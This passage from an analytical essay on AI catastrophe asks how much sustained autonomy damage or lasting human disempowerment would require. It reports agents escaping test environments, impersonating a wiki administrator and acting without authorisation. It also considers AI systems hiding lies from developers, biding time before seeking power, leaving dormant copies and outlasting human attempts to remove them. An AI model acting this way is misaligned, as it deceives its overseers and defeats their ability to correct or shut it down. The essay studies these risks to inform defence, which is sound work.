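|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, read literally | Yes | Yes, if people cannot direct the models | Yes | No |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | No | Only if AI systems actively undermined control | Yes, if regaining it was extremely costly | No |
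| Disenfranchisement (Bales) | No | Yes | Yes, while it lasts | No |
| Permanent disempowerment (Sienicki and Sienicki) | No | Yes | No | Unclear |

In the first hard case, people live long and pleasant lives, but AI systems make every important decision and people cannot change this. This should count as lasting disempowerment because people could not correct the systems' mistakes, however comfortable their lives were. If the systems stopped medical research or halved the food supply, people could only hope that the systems would reverse the decision.

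The outcome may not be bad if people chose this life and are happy with it, but neither fact affects whether they can reverse it. Delegation alone does not permanently disempower people. Sienicki and Sienicki require only that people have a practical ability to challenge important decisions and change the arrangement, not that they supervise every action or understand every machine. A population that leaves all its administration to AI systems but could dismiss them next year still has meaningful influence.

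Bales describes a case in which humans keep most of Earth's resources while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way. Bales calls humanity largely disenfranchised in this case but concedes that some would not call it disempowerment. Whether it counts seems to depend on why the AI systems leave Earth alone. If humans have weapons that deter an attack, they still control their own future on one planet. But if they keep Earth only because the systems happen to care about them a little, they could lose it whenever that changed, which is much closer to lasting disempowerment.

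In the second case, people lose control in 2100 and their descendants win it back in 2200. Sienicki and Sienicki exclude any finite loss of control, so this case doesn't count as lasting disempowerment, even though the AI systems would have sustained adaptive action for a hundred years. Humanity's future remained open. The suffering of the billions of people who would have lived and died without any say belongs in an account of how severe the episode was, though leaving it out of the definition can seem callous.

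Nobody in 2150 would know which kind of loss they were living through, because fifty years without recovery do not prove that recovery is impossible. People would need evidence about whether they could still regain influence, such as whether they could organise without the AI systems detecting it, or whether humans still controlled any essential supplies. Even that evidence might mislead them. Bales mentions the possibility that an AI system would dominate humans only until it had advanced so far that they could neither threaten nor help it, and would then leave them alone. In that case, humans would regain their influence even though they had never had a way to take it back themselves.

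In the third case, a dozen people use obedient AI systems to rule everyone else. This is not loss of control as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it, because the systems would have to be outside anyone's control, and the dozen control them. Humanity isn't disenfranchised in Bales's sense either, because even a single dictator's whims are a form of human influence over civilisation. Yet Bales also accepts that such a group would disempower all other humans, and it would be odd to describe humanity as still in charge when eight billion people have no say.

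The word "humanity" can mean the species or the people who belong to it. On the second meaning, this case counts as lasting disempowerment if the rulers can make their power permanent. AI systems might help them do that by replacing soldiers and officials who could refuse orders. How much autonomy the systems need is a separate question. They may have to work for decades against people who resist, while the rulers choose the goal and approve each important step. That involves a great deal of sustained adaptive action with very little autonomy, whereas the outage involves a lot of autonomy with little sustained adaptive action.

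## How much autonomy a single destructive act requires

One brief act by an AI system can do very large damage if the conditions for it already exist. The damage depends mostly on how much access the AI system has, how far a fault spreads through the affected systems, and how long people take to interrupt it. People usually create all of these conditions themselves, for ordinary commercial reasons, before anything goes wrong, so the AI system may only have to do the wrong thing once.

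### Access, spread and interruption

The agent's only contribution to the one-hour outage was a mistake. The contractor had given it permission to change systems at banks, hospitals and power companies. Businesses that depended on those companies stopped too, and engineers needed an hour to cut the agent off.

A rough formula shows how the conditions combine. Let *a* be the number of organisations that the agent disables directly, *k* the number of others that each of them brings to a halt, *c* the hourly loss of a halted organisation, and *T* the hours until services return. The total loss is then

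$$L = a\,(1+k)\,c\,T$$

Suppose the agent disables 1,000 organisations, each of these halts two others, and every halted organisation loses $100,000 an hour. The total loss is $3 billion if services return after ten hours and $300 million if they return after one. Real losses grow less evenly, since a hospital with generators loses little in its first hour without power and a great deal on the third day. The formula does not include how long the AI system itself runs. Because *T* includes repairs, services can be out for days even if people stop the agent within minutes.

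Software has caused widespread damage without any AI agent. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers by Microsoft's estimate, fewer than 1% of the total. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand, and Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. The insurance firm Parametrix put the direct losses of Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. Customers had given CrowdStrike's software the deep access to their computers that security software needs, and the update caused this damage without planning, adapting or hiding.

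Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" to explain how small faults become large ones. In a complex system whose parts depend tightly on one another, minor failures can interact in ways nobody foresaw, even if each part seems to work as intended. Chin's example is a highly optimised global supply chain, in which a small disruption could set off a rapid collapse. An attacker would have to plan less of the damage to such a system, because one failure can cause others.

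Chin also distinguishes harm that a model causes by succeeding at something people do not want from harm it causes by failing at something they do want. The outage is an example of the second kind. The distinction matters for the short-horizon argument because an agent that loses track of its progress and copes badly with surprises is less likely to take over a country but, if people have given it enough access, more likely to wipe the country's systems by accident.

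People may interrupt an attack within minutes or not at all. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had its own testers attack a government services body and a water operator at the same time. Staff at one organisation disconnected the infected computers within 2 to 20 minutes. Staff at the other missed the real alarms among thousands of false ones and never responded. The testers reached the most sensitive systems at both, so even a fast response did not guarantee protection.

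It is unclear how many agents hold access as wide as the contractor's. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, suggests that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life as companies build agents into complex economic and technical systems. But companies can also improve all the conditions in the formula. They can keep backups where no agent can reach them and try a change on a few machines before sending it to all of them, as CrowdStrike began to do after its failure. The argument shows that one act can be enough, but not how often the necessary conditions will exist.

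### When the preparation takes months

The main objection is that a brief final act may follow a very long effort. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for a few hours, after roughly six months inside the power companies' networks. They needed that time to learn how the companies ran their equipment, and they had to avoid detection throughout. Weapons also take physical work. Somebody has to obtain materials and equipment, then make and test the weapon, and quick thinking shortens only part of this work.

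The objection also applies to accidents, because engineers build power grids and payment systems to survive the failure of any single part, so a random mistake usually does fairly little harm. Someone who wants to do very large damage must find a combination of failures that the designers missed and cause them together while defenders try to prevent it. If an AI system must do all this itself, the final act may last a minute, but the catastrophe still requires months of sustained adaptive action. The first premise of the short-horizon argument would then hold for single incidents too.

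However, the objection shows only that the preparation has to come from somewhere. It can come from ordinary deployment, as when CrowdStrike's customers installed its software, or from carelessness. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. The models still had to find those credentials, but people had left them exposed. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), making a similar point about attacks in general. He attributes the growing risk to weaknesses that organisations have tolerated "for far too long" and that attackers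 can now find and exploit on a huge scale.

Other software can also do part of the preparation. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has seen this rise since September. The attackers run AI agents inside ready-made hacking software designed for testing defences, and combine it with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses involved were new and that the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, but the speed, scale, persistence and cost of the attacks had changed.

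People can also supply the planning. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's account of existential risk from AI concerns systems that combine advanced capabilities, the ability to make and carry out plans, and an understanding of what they could gain from power over people. But a single destructive act does not require an AI system with all three. An intelligence agency could use an AI system that is superb at breaking into networks and manipulating people but never sets itself a goal. Officers would choose the targets and decide when to act, when to lie low and what to do when the victim responds, while the AI system carried out each piece of work. Stuxnet, a program that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, is a precedent without AI. The people behind it spent years planning and gathering intelligence, and the program itself could not plan.

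An AI system that can work reliably for only an hour at a time may be very dangerous if people can connect those hours of work into a campaign. One could count the officers and the AI system as a single agent with all three properties, and the catastrophe does take as much planning in total as before. But the short-horizon argument is about what the AI system can sustain, and here the officers sustain the plan.

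Relying on people has drawbacks for the attacker, because officers can direct only so many AI systems at once and their messages and purchases leave evidence for investigators. It is harder to judge how much danger the AI system adds. If the officers could have done the same damage without it, the danger already existed. The AI system adds to that danger to the extent that it makes the work faster or cheaper, or lets less skilled people do it.

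### An unaided attack on a hardened network

An AI system might also do the preparation itself, much faster than people would. The best evidence comes from *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), in which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports the results of a test on its hardest simulated company network to date.

The network, called Zero Energy, belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC reviewed its design. AISI deliberately left a weak path for models to find in its earlier networks, but not in this one. The company's office, management and research systems were in separate parts of the network. Each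 model started with a connection to the network but no account on it, and was told only to gain administrative control of the research part.

| OpenAI model | Success in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (older) | none | no success | no success |

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve runs is a small sample, but a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all twelve only about 5% of the time, so GPT-6.2 Astra's rate under these conditions is probably higher than 78%. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the models formed hypotheses about the services they were attacking, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this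 behaviour on its earlier networks.

Both Astra models therefore carried out long, multi-step attacks and dealt with unexpected technical obstacles without human help. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still said that agents often failed to adapt to such obstacles. The result also weakens the objection that a destructive act requires long preparation, at least where the preparation is digital. An AI system may need a day or two and a few hundred dollars to find a way into a well-built network.

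AISI's report describes important limits of the test. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against cyberattacks, so the results do not show what ordinary users can do. The network's computers had automated protection, but no security staff monitored the network, and no person or AI system responded to the intrusion. The test therefore showed the models adapting to obstacles but not to people resisting them, which sustained adaptive action also requires. AISI had also turned off a built-in Windows protection for technical reasons, and a mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

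Zero Energy was also small, with no cloud services, real users or forgotten old equipment. These differences from most companies' networks could make a real attack either easier or harder. The models also did no damage; their task ended when they recovered an administrator's credential. In terms of the formula, the test is evidence about how an AI system could gain access to an organisation's systems. It provides no evidence about how far a fault would spread or how long repairs would take, so it does not show whether the same models could cause a long blackout.

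Other tests suggest that success is less reliable on different targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 59% on simulated attacks that require planning, adaptation and recovery from failures, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a separate set of challenges that use real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of those rated hard and none of those in the top category.

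People chose the target in all these tests, but an attack may not always require a person to do so. AISI has disclosed that AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation.

### What each kind of damage requires

How much an AI system must do depends on the kind of damage and on who does the preparation. In the comparison below, "low" means one act or a short burst of acts, with no need to adapt. "Moderate" means hours or days of work with many steps, mainly against technical obstacles. "Long-lasting" means weeks or more of work, usually against people the AI system must deceive or outmanoeuvre. These labels describe the length and difficulty of the AI system's own effort, so an agent that acts for one minute without anyone's approval still counts as low.

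| Damage | If others have done the preparation | If the AI system must do everything |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure outage | Low | Moderate if nobody is watching, long-lasting against active defenders |
| Financial ruin | Low for a sudden crash or the ruin of one firm | Moderate to long-lasting for theft on a large scale |
| Mass casualties | Low | Long-lasting in most cases |

An accidental outage requires an agent with permission to change many important systems, and backups that the agent can also reach or that are slow to restore. Operators and their suppliers create both conditions. The agent does not have to plan, adapt or hide, since nobody is looking for an attacker. CrowdStrike's update shows that a fault in trusted software can cost billions of dollars under such conditions, so an outage of that size requires little autonomy.

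A deliberate outage is harder for an AI system that starts from outside, because it must get in, find the systems that control physical equipment and stay hidden until it acts. In an early sign of this ability, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed *Cooling Tower*, AISI's simulation of an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 tries, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. No earlier model had completed it. AISI cautioned at the time that its simulations lacked active defenders and did not penalise a model for setting off alarms. Real plants also have staff who can run some equipment by hand, and safety devices that can't be reached over a network.

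A moderate amount of sustained work might therefore be enough against a poorly monitored operator, such as the one where nobody responded to the American testers. Against a well-defended operator, the AI system would have to keep adapting, perhaps for weeks, as people tried to remove it. NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns that the UK faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

Financial markets are already fast enough for a brief error to be very expensive. An undated article, *How might things go wrong even without an agentic AI?*, cites the 2010 "flash crash" as an example of software making decisions too quickly for people to react. On 6 May that year, automated trading helped push a leading index of American shares down by about 9% from the previous day's close, with most of the fall in a few minutes. Two years later, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading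 firm, lost about $460 million in 45 minutes and brought the firm close to collapse. Software needs little autonomy to ruin a firm this way, because brokers and exchanges supply the access and speed, and the losses can happen without planning or concealment.

Ruining a whole economy in one act is less straightforward. In the 2010 flash crash, prices recovered most of their sudden drop within about twenty minutes, and exchanges cancelled thousands of the most abnormal trades. A crash would become a lasting collapse only if many firms were so deep in debt, and so exposed to one another, that the first failures brought down the rest before central banks could lend to them. Those firms and their lenders would have created that weakness over years. The AI system's part could still be short, but authorities can interrupt a crash by halting trade and reversing transactions, and they have no similar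 way to interrupt the wiping of a database.

Theft requires more autonomy from the AI system. An agent that robbed 500 companies would have to choose targets, adapt as banks warned one another, and hide the money, because courts can return whatever the police find. If the agent did all this itself, it would need at least a moderate amount of sustained, adaptive action, and probably a long effort to keep the money. Human accomplices could do much of this work, including keeping the money hidden over the long term.

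Whether causing mass casualties requires sustained action depends heavily on how many deaths count as mass casualties. An AI system that sets drug doses in many hospitals could kill more than 50 people through one shared flaw. This would require little autonomy, because the hospitals would already have given the system control over doses. An outage might kill more people if it cut off power or water for long enough. It is much less clear that such an accident could kill millions, since the deaths would build up over days or weeks while people worked to restore services and find substitutes.

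Deaths on that scale would more likely involve a weapon. Chin treats chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks as deliberate acts by humans who use a capable model to work more efficiently. People supply the intention and the materials, do the physical work and hide it from the police. The objection is right that the preparation may take months or years, but the AI system may only answer questions, which doesn't require it to act by itself. A chatbot with no tools and a very short time horizon could make a large difference if its answers helped the attackers overcome an obstacle that would otherwise have stopped them.

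An AI system that tried to do the same thing alone would face the hardest preparation of any case here. It would need to get materials and equipment and find people or machines to do the physical work. It would also have to mislead suppliers and investigators throughout, and recover from failed attempts without attracting attention. This preparation would be long-lasting and adaptive, and Zero Energy provides little evidence about it because everything the models needed there was on a network.

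Governments could remove most of that work by giving an AI system control of weapons they had already built and the authority to use them. The armed forces would have positioned the weapons and connected them to the system, so it would need little autonomy to use them. One wrong decision could kill thousands of people before an officer could intervene. An AI system might have to do little to start a nuclear war or a pandemic, but whether either could also end humanity is a separate question.

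## Why keeping control away from humans may require sustained action

A destructive act is over once the damage is done, but an AI system that takes control from people could lose it again the next day. The case for thinking that lasting disempowerment requires sustained adaptive action starts from this difference:

1. People would notice that an AI system was taking control.
2. They would try to stop it, and if one method failed they would try others.
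3. To keep control, the system would have to defeat each of these attempts.
4. It would also need working computers and electricity throughout, and at present people supply both.
5. The system would therefore have to keep acting, and keep adapting, for as long as people could resist.

Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses "correction" to mean that people notice an AI system gaining power in ways nobody intended and prevent it from getting or keeping that power. Correction could be as easy as shutting down a system that tries to open a Bitcoin wallet, or very hard if a system has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world. Carlsmith thinks a system that seeks power is far from guaranteed to keep it, especially on a large scale. An AI system that outperforms the best individual humans may still be weaker than a large organisation of humans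 with their own AI tools, and it would face the defences that exist at that time, not today's.

### Whether people notice and respond

The incidents of 2026 give mixed evidence about whether people notice when AI agents act without authorisation. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, counts three major cases by early September in which AI agents got out of closed test environments and took unauthorised actions. In the most recently disclosed case, agents from OpenAI used an old German-language wiki as a message board and imitated one of its administrators. OpenAI apparently knew about this for many months before the public did, while the governments and other companies that might have responded were unaware of it. Moody's count also can't include incidents that nobody detected.

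An AI system that avoids notice may still need sustained action, because hiding from investigators for years is a long task that requires adapting to what they do. Carlsmith points out that a system with long-term aims might instead behave well long after people deploy it, because an open bid for power is not yet worth the risk. Waiting like this is easier than hiding, since the system would just be doing its job, but it would still have to keep the same aim for all that time and then win whatever contest followed.

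People do respond to incidents, at least public ones. For example, OpenAI paused training in the summer of 2026, and that September a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), the president of METR discussed a case involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and patterns across the industry. Carlsmith expects that more serious failures could lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements, and perhaps to bans that now seem out of the question. There are precedents, since nuclear accidents contributed to a large reduction in nuclear power use in countries such as the United States, and societies have mostly avoided human cloning.

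But a response may be too weak to work. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus on climate change in the 1980s, but the problem is still unsolved. Carlsmith expects some companies and governments to go on using risky AI systems for profit or advantage, which would pressure more cautious ones to do the same. Some repairs may also hide the fault, as when a model penalised for lying learns to avoid only the lies that developers would detect. More capable systems would also be better at predicting which attempts people would catch, so warnings could become rarer even as the danger grew.

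People would therefore probably respond to an attempted takeover, but it is much less certain that they would respond well. How well they respond affects how much autonomy a takeover requires. If governments spend ten years arguing about whether to act, the AI system doesn't have to defeat them during those years.

### What independent survival would take

METR explained in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that rogue replication, in which AI systems obtain and defend the resources to run without people, would require much more reliability than METR's programming tests. A system would have to carry out complex operations while police or fraud investigators were looking for it. It may be caught after one mistake, whereas a programmer can rerun code that fails. METR also noted that AI agents that could solve many hour-long programming tasks still made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending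 machine or organising a simple party.

METR's reassurance about replication covered only the six months after that report, and the best models have since passed the 20-hour limit it assumed. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published in November, adds that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. The 2025 forecast can therefore no longer rule out that an AI system could now survive independently, although none of this shows that one could.

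Better evidence comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which found that AI agents inside leading AI companies could plausibly have started small unauthorised deployments but could not have kept them running against a determined effort to shut them down. This fits the view that keeping control is harder than taking the first step. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found the agents weak at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what opponents would do, all of which they would need in a long contest with people. However, METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months, so the gap between agents' ability to start them and to keep them running may already be narrower.

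An AI system that wanted to last would also have to look after its physical surroundings. Gruetzemacher lists five things that an advanced AI system would need in order to operate worldwide:

- data centres;
- networks;
- autonomous robots;
- factories and other production;
- electricity generation and distribution.

People now run and repair nearly all of these. The system would have to replace those people with machines or keep them working for it. Carlsmith mentions payment, promises, persuasion and threats as ways to keep them working. Replacing the workers is slow and conspicuous, since a single modern chip factory costs billions of dollars.

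For a while, a data centre's staff may keep a system's computers running for their own commercial reasons, not knowing or not minding whom they are serving. The system would then need money more than it needed engineers. This help would probably end when people recognised the system as a threat, and the argument from human response is about what happens after that.

Gruetzemacher's plan for the human response has two stages. In containment, people cut the AI system off from the infrastructure it depends on, so that it can't operate freely. In neutralisation, they make sure no working part of it remains before they restore the infrastructure. If they skip the second stage, hidden copies may start again as soon as the networks return. The surest way to prevent this is to leave some of the networks off indefinitely or replace the equipment, at enormous cost.

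The third premise is too strong, because an AI system does not need to defeat every human attempt. It can lose badly, leave dormant copies behind and try again later, as long as it survives the attempts that could remove it for good. The contest also continues only if people keep trying, and they may give up first. Carlsmith considers cases in which removing an AI system would require something as extreme as destroying all existing computers, and people decide to share power with it instead. But Carlsmith doubts that this would be stable, since the system would still have reasons and opportunities to seek more power.

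### From a trillion dollars of damage to disempowerment

Carlsmith, unusually, gives separate probabilities for great damage and for permanent disempowerment. The estimates cover six steps, each assuming that all the earlier ones have happened. They concern highly capable AI systems that can plan and that understand the value of power.

| Step | Estimate, given the earlier steps | Chance of getting this far |
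|---|---|---|
| Such systems are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans | 40% | 5.4% |
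| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

On these figures, there is a 13.5% chance that by 2070 power-seeking AI systems do more than $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. In 60% of those cases, people are not permanently disempowered. Carlsmith's reason is that there is a large gap between that much damage and a complete loss of human power, particularly if AI capabilities grow slowly enough for people to react. The remaining 40% is still a high probability, because Carlsmith thinks a world that had already failed to prevent such damage would be in a dire position.

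The two estimates do not quite match the distinction between single-incident damage and lasting disempowerment. The trillion dollars is a total for all the power-seeking systems, so it could build up from thousands of thefts and attacks over several years. It also leaves out accidents, however large. The agent in the one-hour outage was not seeking power, so its damage would not count. Carlsmith's figures therefore support the narrower point that AI systems could do enormous harm while trying to gain power and still fail to keep it.

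Carlsmith asks readers not to put too much weight on the numbers. When he used low and high values for each step, his overall estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, tried the exercise in the Alignment Newsletter and got 3%, then thought 4% was more accurate. His estimate differed from Carlsmith's mainly because he had more confidence in possible remedies.

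In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He did not publish new figures for the separate steps with it, so it is unclear whether he had become more pessimistic about human responses. Faster AI progress alone probably does not explain the change. Even if such systems were certain to be feasible by 2070, and the other figures stayed the same, the total would be about 8%, or nearly 10% with the point or two Carlsmith would add for scenarios outside the six steps.

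### One failure or one success

Simple arithmetic shows why keeping control could be so much harder than doing damage. Suppose people make 300 attempts to remove an AI system from power for good, and it has a 99% chance of surviving each one. If the attempts are independent, its chance of surviving all of them is

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$$

or about 5%. Now suppose that AI systems make 300 independent attempts at a single destructive act, each with only a 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is

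$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.951$$

or about 95%. A system that wins 99% of the time will probably lose control, while systems that fail 99% of the time will probably cause a disaster. One failure is enough to end the system's control, and one success is enough for the disaster. To have an even chance of surviving all 300 attempts, the AI system would need to survive each with a probability of about 99.77%.

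The destructive attempts can also come from separate systems. For example, 300 agents at 300 companies could each have one chance to make a terrible mistake. They would not need a shared plan, and none would have to persist after failing.

The number 300 is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on the attempts being independent. Suppose an AI system is equally likely to be vastly stronger than its human opponents or only somewhat stronger, and nobody knows which. It survives each attempt 99.99% of the time if it is vastly stronger and 98% of the time if it is somewhat stronger. The average is still about 99%. But the vastly stronger system would have a 97% chance of surviving all 300 attempts, while the other would almost never survive them all. The overall chance of survival is about 49%, nearly ten times the earlier figure.

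Shared causes affect destruction in the same way. If each destructive attempt has a 2% chance of success in a badly defended world and a 0.01% chance in a well-defended one, and both worlds are equally likely, the chance of at least one success in 300 attempts is 51%. It would be 95% if the attempts were independent and each had the same average chance of about 1%, so shared causes almost eliminate the contrast between keeping control and doing damage in this example.

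Real contests probably fall between these cases. People who fail with one method try another, which makes their attempts more independent. But if an AI system is much better than people at predicting what its opponents will do, it will have that advantage in every attempt. Destructive attempts aren't independent either, since a failed attack can lead defenders to fix whatever made it possible. The argument from human response is therefore strong if the AI system is only slightly superior to its opponents, and much weaker if it is far superior.

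Repetition can also work against people. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that Carlsmith's chain of steps addresses whether humanity avoids a catastrophe, when humanity needs to reach a state where one is extremely unlikely. Each powerful new AI system is another opportunity for a takeover. If 300 of them each had an independent 1% chance of taking and keeping control despite all human resistance, the chance that at least one succeeds would again be 95%. Defeating one AI system gives people time, but they are safe only if they use it to make later systems less dangerous.

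### How the risk of losing power could fall

Surviving 300 attempts is still not the same as keeping power permanently. Let $r_n$ be the chance that an AI system loses power in round *n*, if it has kept power until then. The chance that it never loses power is

$$P(\text{forever}) = (1-r_1)(1-r_2)(1-r_3)\cdots$$

If the risk is the same in every round, this product shrinks towards zero, however small the risk is, so the system eventually loses power. At a risk of 1% a year, it is more likely than not to have lost power within 69 years. At 0.01% a year, reaching that point takes about 6,900 years.

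The result is different if the risk falls quickly. Suppose it starts at 10% and halves in each round:

$$(1-0.1)(1-0.05)(1-0.025)(1-0.0125)\cdots \approx 0.81$$

The AI system then has an 81% chance of keeping power forever. Nearly all the risk of losing it comes in the first five rounds, which the system has about an 82% chance of surviving. The infinitely many rounds after that lower its chance by less than one percentage point.

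If the risk fell more slowly, the system would be certain to lose power eventually. Suppose the risk is 10% divided by the round number, so 10% in the first round, 5% in the second, about 3.3% in the third and so on. The system then has about a 53% chance of surviving 300 rounds and about a 24% chance of surviving a million. Provided that no single round makes defeat certain, power can last forever only if the risks from all the rounds add up to a finite number. Risks that start at 10% and halve each round add up to 20%, while the sum of the more slowly falling risks grows without limit.

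The risk that people will remove an AI system could fall quickly. Gruetzemacher describes a short period just after an escape when a capable system has not yet spread or built up reserves, so it still depends on a few computers that people can identify. If it survives that period, it becomes much harder to remove. Each later victory may take away something people could have used against it, such as a power station they could shut down or an army that would obey them. Once people have no means of resistance left, the system does not need to keep adapting to them.

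The fifth premise therefore needs correcting. For disempowerment to last, an AI system has to keep outwitting people only until the risk of losing power is falling fast enough, not for as long as the disempowerment lasts. How long that takes depends on what counts as a round. Five rounds are a long campaign if each is a year of political and military struggle against people who resist, but they take less than a working day if each is an hour in which defenders try to cut off the system's computers. In the extreme case, one act removes all opposition in the first round and the risk then drops to zero. An act that killed everyone would do this, as might the release of a hazard that continues without any AI system.

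The risk could also rise if people studied the system and found its weaknesses, or if a rival AI system attacked it. But people would not necessarily regain their influence if a rival defeated it. Carlsmith compares humanity's possible position with that of chimpanzees, which remain disempowered even though no single human or institution rules the world and humans compete with one another all the time. For lasting disempowerment, $r_n$ should be the chance that humans regain meaningful influence in a given round, which could be much lower than the chance that any particular AI system loses power.

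### How an order might be kept stable

Every empire so far has either ended or changed a great deal, so history gives little reason to expect any order to last forever. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that this could change with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They define "lock-in" as an event after which far fewer long-run futures remain likely, at least for some important feature of the world. They claim that once AGI exists, people could build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

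Governments have fallen because foreigners invaded, leaders died, new technology favoured new values, or soldiers and officials rebelled. A single world power would have no foreign rivals, and AI systems would not age. Replacing human soldiers and officials with loyal AI systems would remove the people whose cooperation a rebellion needs. This last change may matter most. An analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing, which implies that death is not the main reason dictatorships end.

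The institution would first have to preserve its goal. It could store the goal in many copies, or in the minds of AI systems that would judge new situations, and use error correction to repair any damage. If each copy of a piece of information has an independent 1% chance of becoming corrupted, the chance that a majority are wrong is about 0.03% with three copies and about 0.001% with five. Keeping copies in different parts of the world would also protect against fires and earthquakes, but these measures would not remove a flaw that all the copies shared from the start.

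The institution would also have to stop its AI systems from gradually acquiring different goals as they learned. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest often resetting the systems to a version that others have thoroughly tested, having several copies make important decisions by majority vote, and using trusted systems to supervise those that need to remember more. If these measures worked, the institution could pursue one goal for millions of years even though many of its AI systems worked only for short periods.

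Learning would threaten such an institution, because new experiences might change its systems' goals. The most cautious version would halt progress in technology and philosophy so that its systems rarely encountered anything new. The authors are especially confident that such an institution could last millions of years on Earth, because it could do so even if it stagnated completely. A stagnant institution would need sustained action, such as making repairs and watching for rebellion, but very little adaptation.

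Watching for rebellion could be expensive. Finnveden and his co-authors consider assigning an AI system to watch each person, though they think this is much more than stability would require. In 2022, renting enough computing power to match a human brain cost roughly $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people day and night would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the output of the world economy. Computing would have to become several hundred times cheaper, or the economy much larger, for the cost to fall to about 1% of output. Finnveden and his co-authors expect AGI to help with both.

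The institution could first make itself stable enough to last a few decades, then spend those decades learning how to last for centuries. This is one way the risk of losing power might fall quickly enough for control to become permanent.

These arguments mainly concern the later rounds of the contest. Finnveden and his co-authors assume that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance, and they do not explain how an AI system could gain it while people resisted. They also assume that someone has learned to make AI systems reliably loyal to a chosen goal, and they do not discuss whether a stable order could follow a takeover by AI systems whose goals nobody had intended. After a takeover, such systems might face a similar problem, because they would have to keep their copies and successors loyal.

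Other writers disagree about how far an argument can rely on lock-in. Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be humanity's most important century, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* he calls lock-in a weak point of that case and describes his main treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy". In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, the philosopher William MacAskill is not confident that the events that could determine the long-term future will happen, but thinks them likely enough to justify work on them now. These events include the creation of institutions enforced by AGI, a global concentration of power and the settlement of space.

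In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objects to the word "forever", arguing that even a power that dominated Earth for a very long time would have to compete with expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. If so, no order on Earth would be strictly permanent. But an alien conquest would not give humans back their influence, and neither people alive today nor any descendants they could plausibly plan for would have a way to recover it during those billion years.

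## Single acts whose effects are permanent

An AI system would not need to keep acting if its first act started something that continued without it. The argument that lasting outcomes require sustained adaptive action rests on the assumption that people will recover what they lost unless the AI system stops them. That assumption fails if a disease, a war or a later AI system stops them instead. The autonomy required then depends largely on how far such a process can go by itself and how much work it takes to start.

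### Hazards that continue by themselves

A pandemic spreads from person to person even if whoever released the pathogen is gone. It slows when the survivors are immune or keep apart. A nuclear war continues because people decide to keep firing. If an AI system caused one launch, through a false warning or through authority a government had given it, officers in other countries would have minutes to decide whether to fire back, and each new launch would give someone else a reason to fire, even if the AI system did nothing more.

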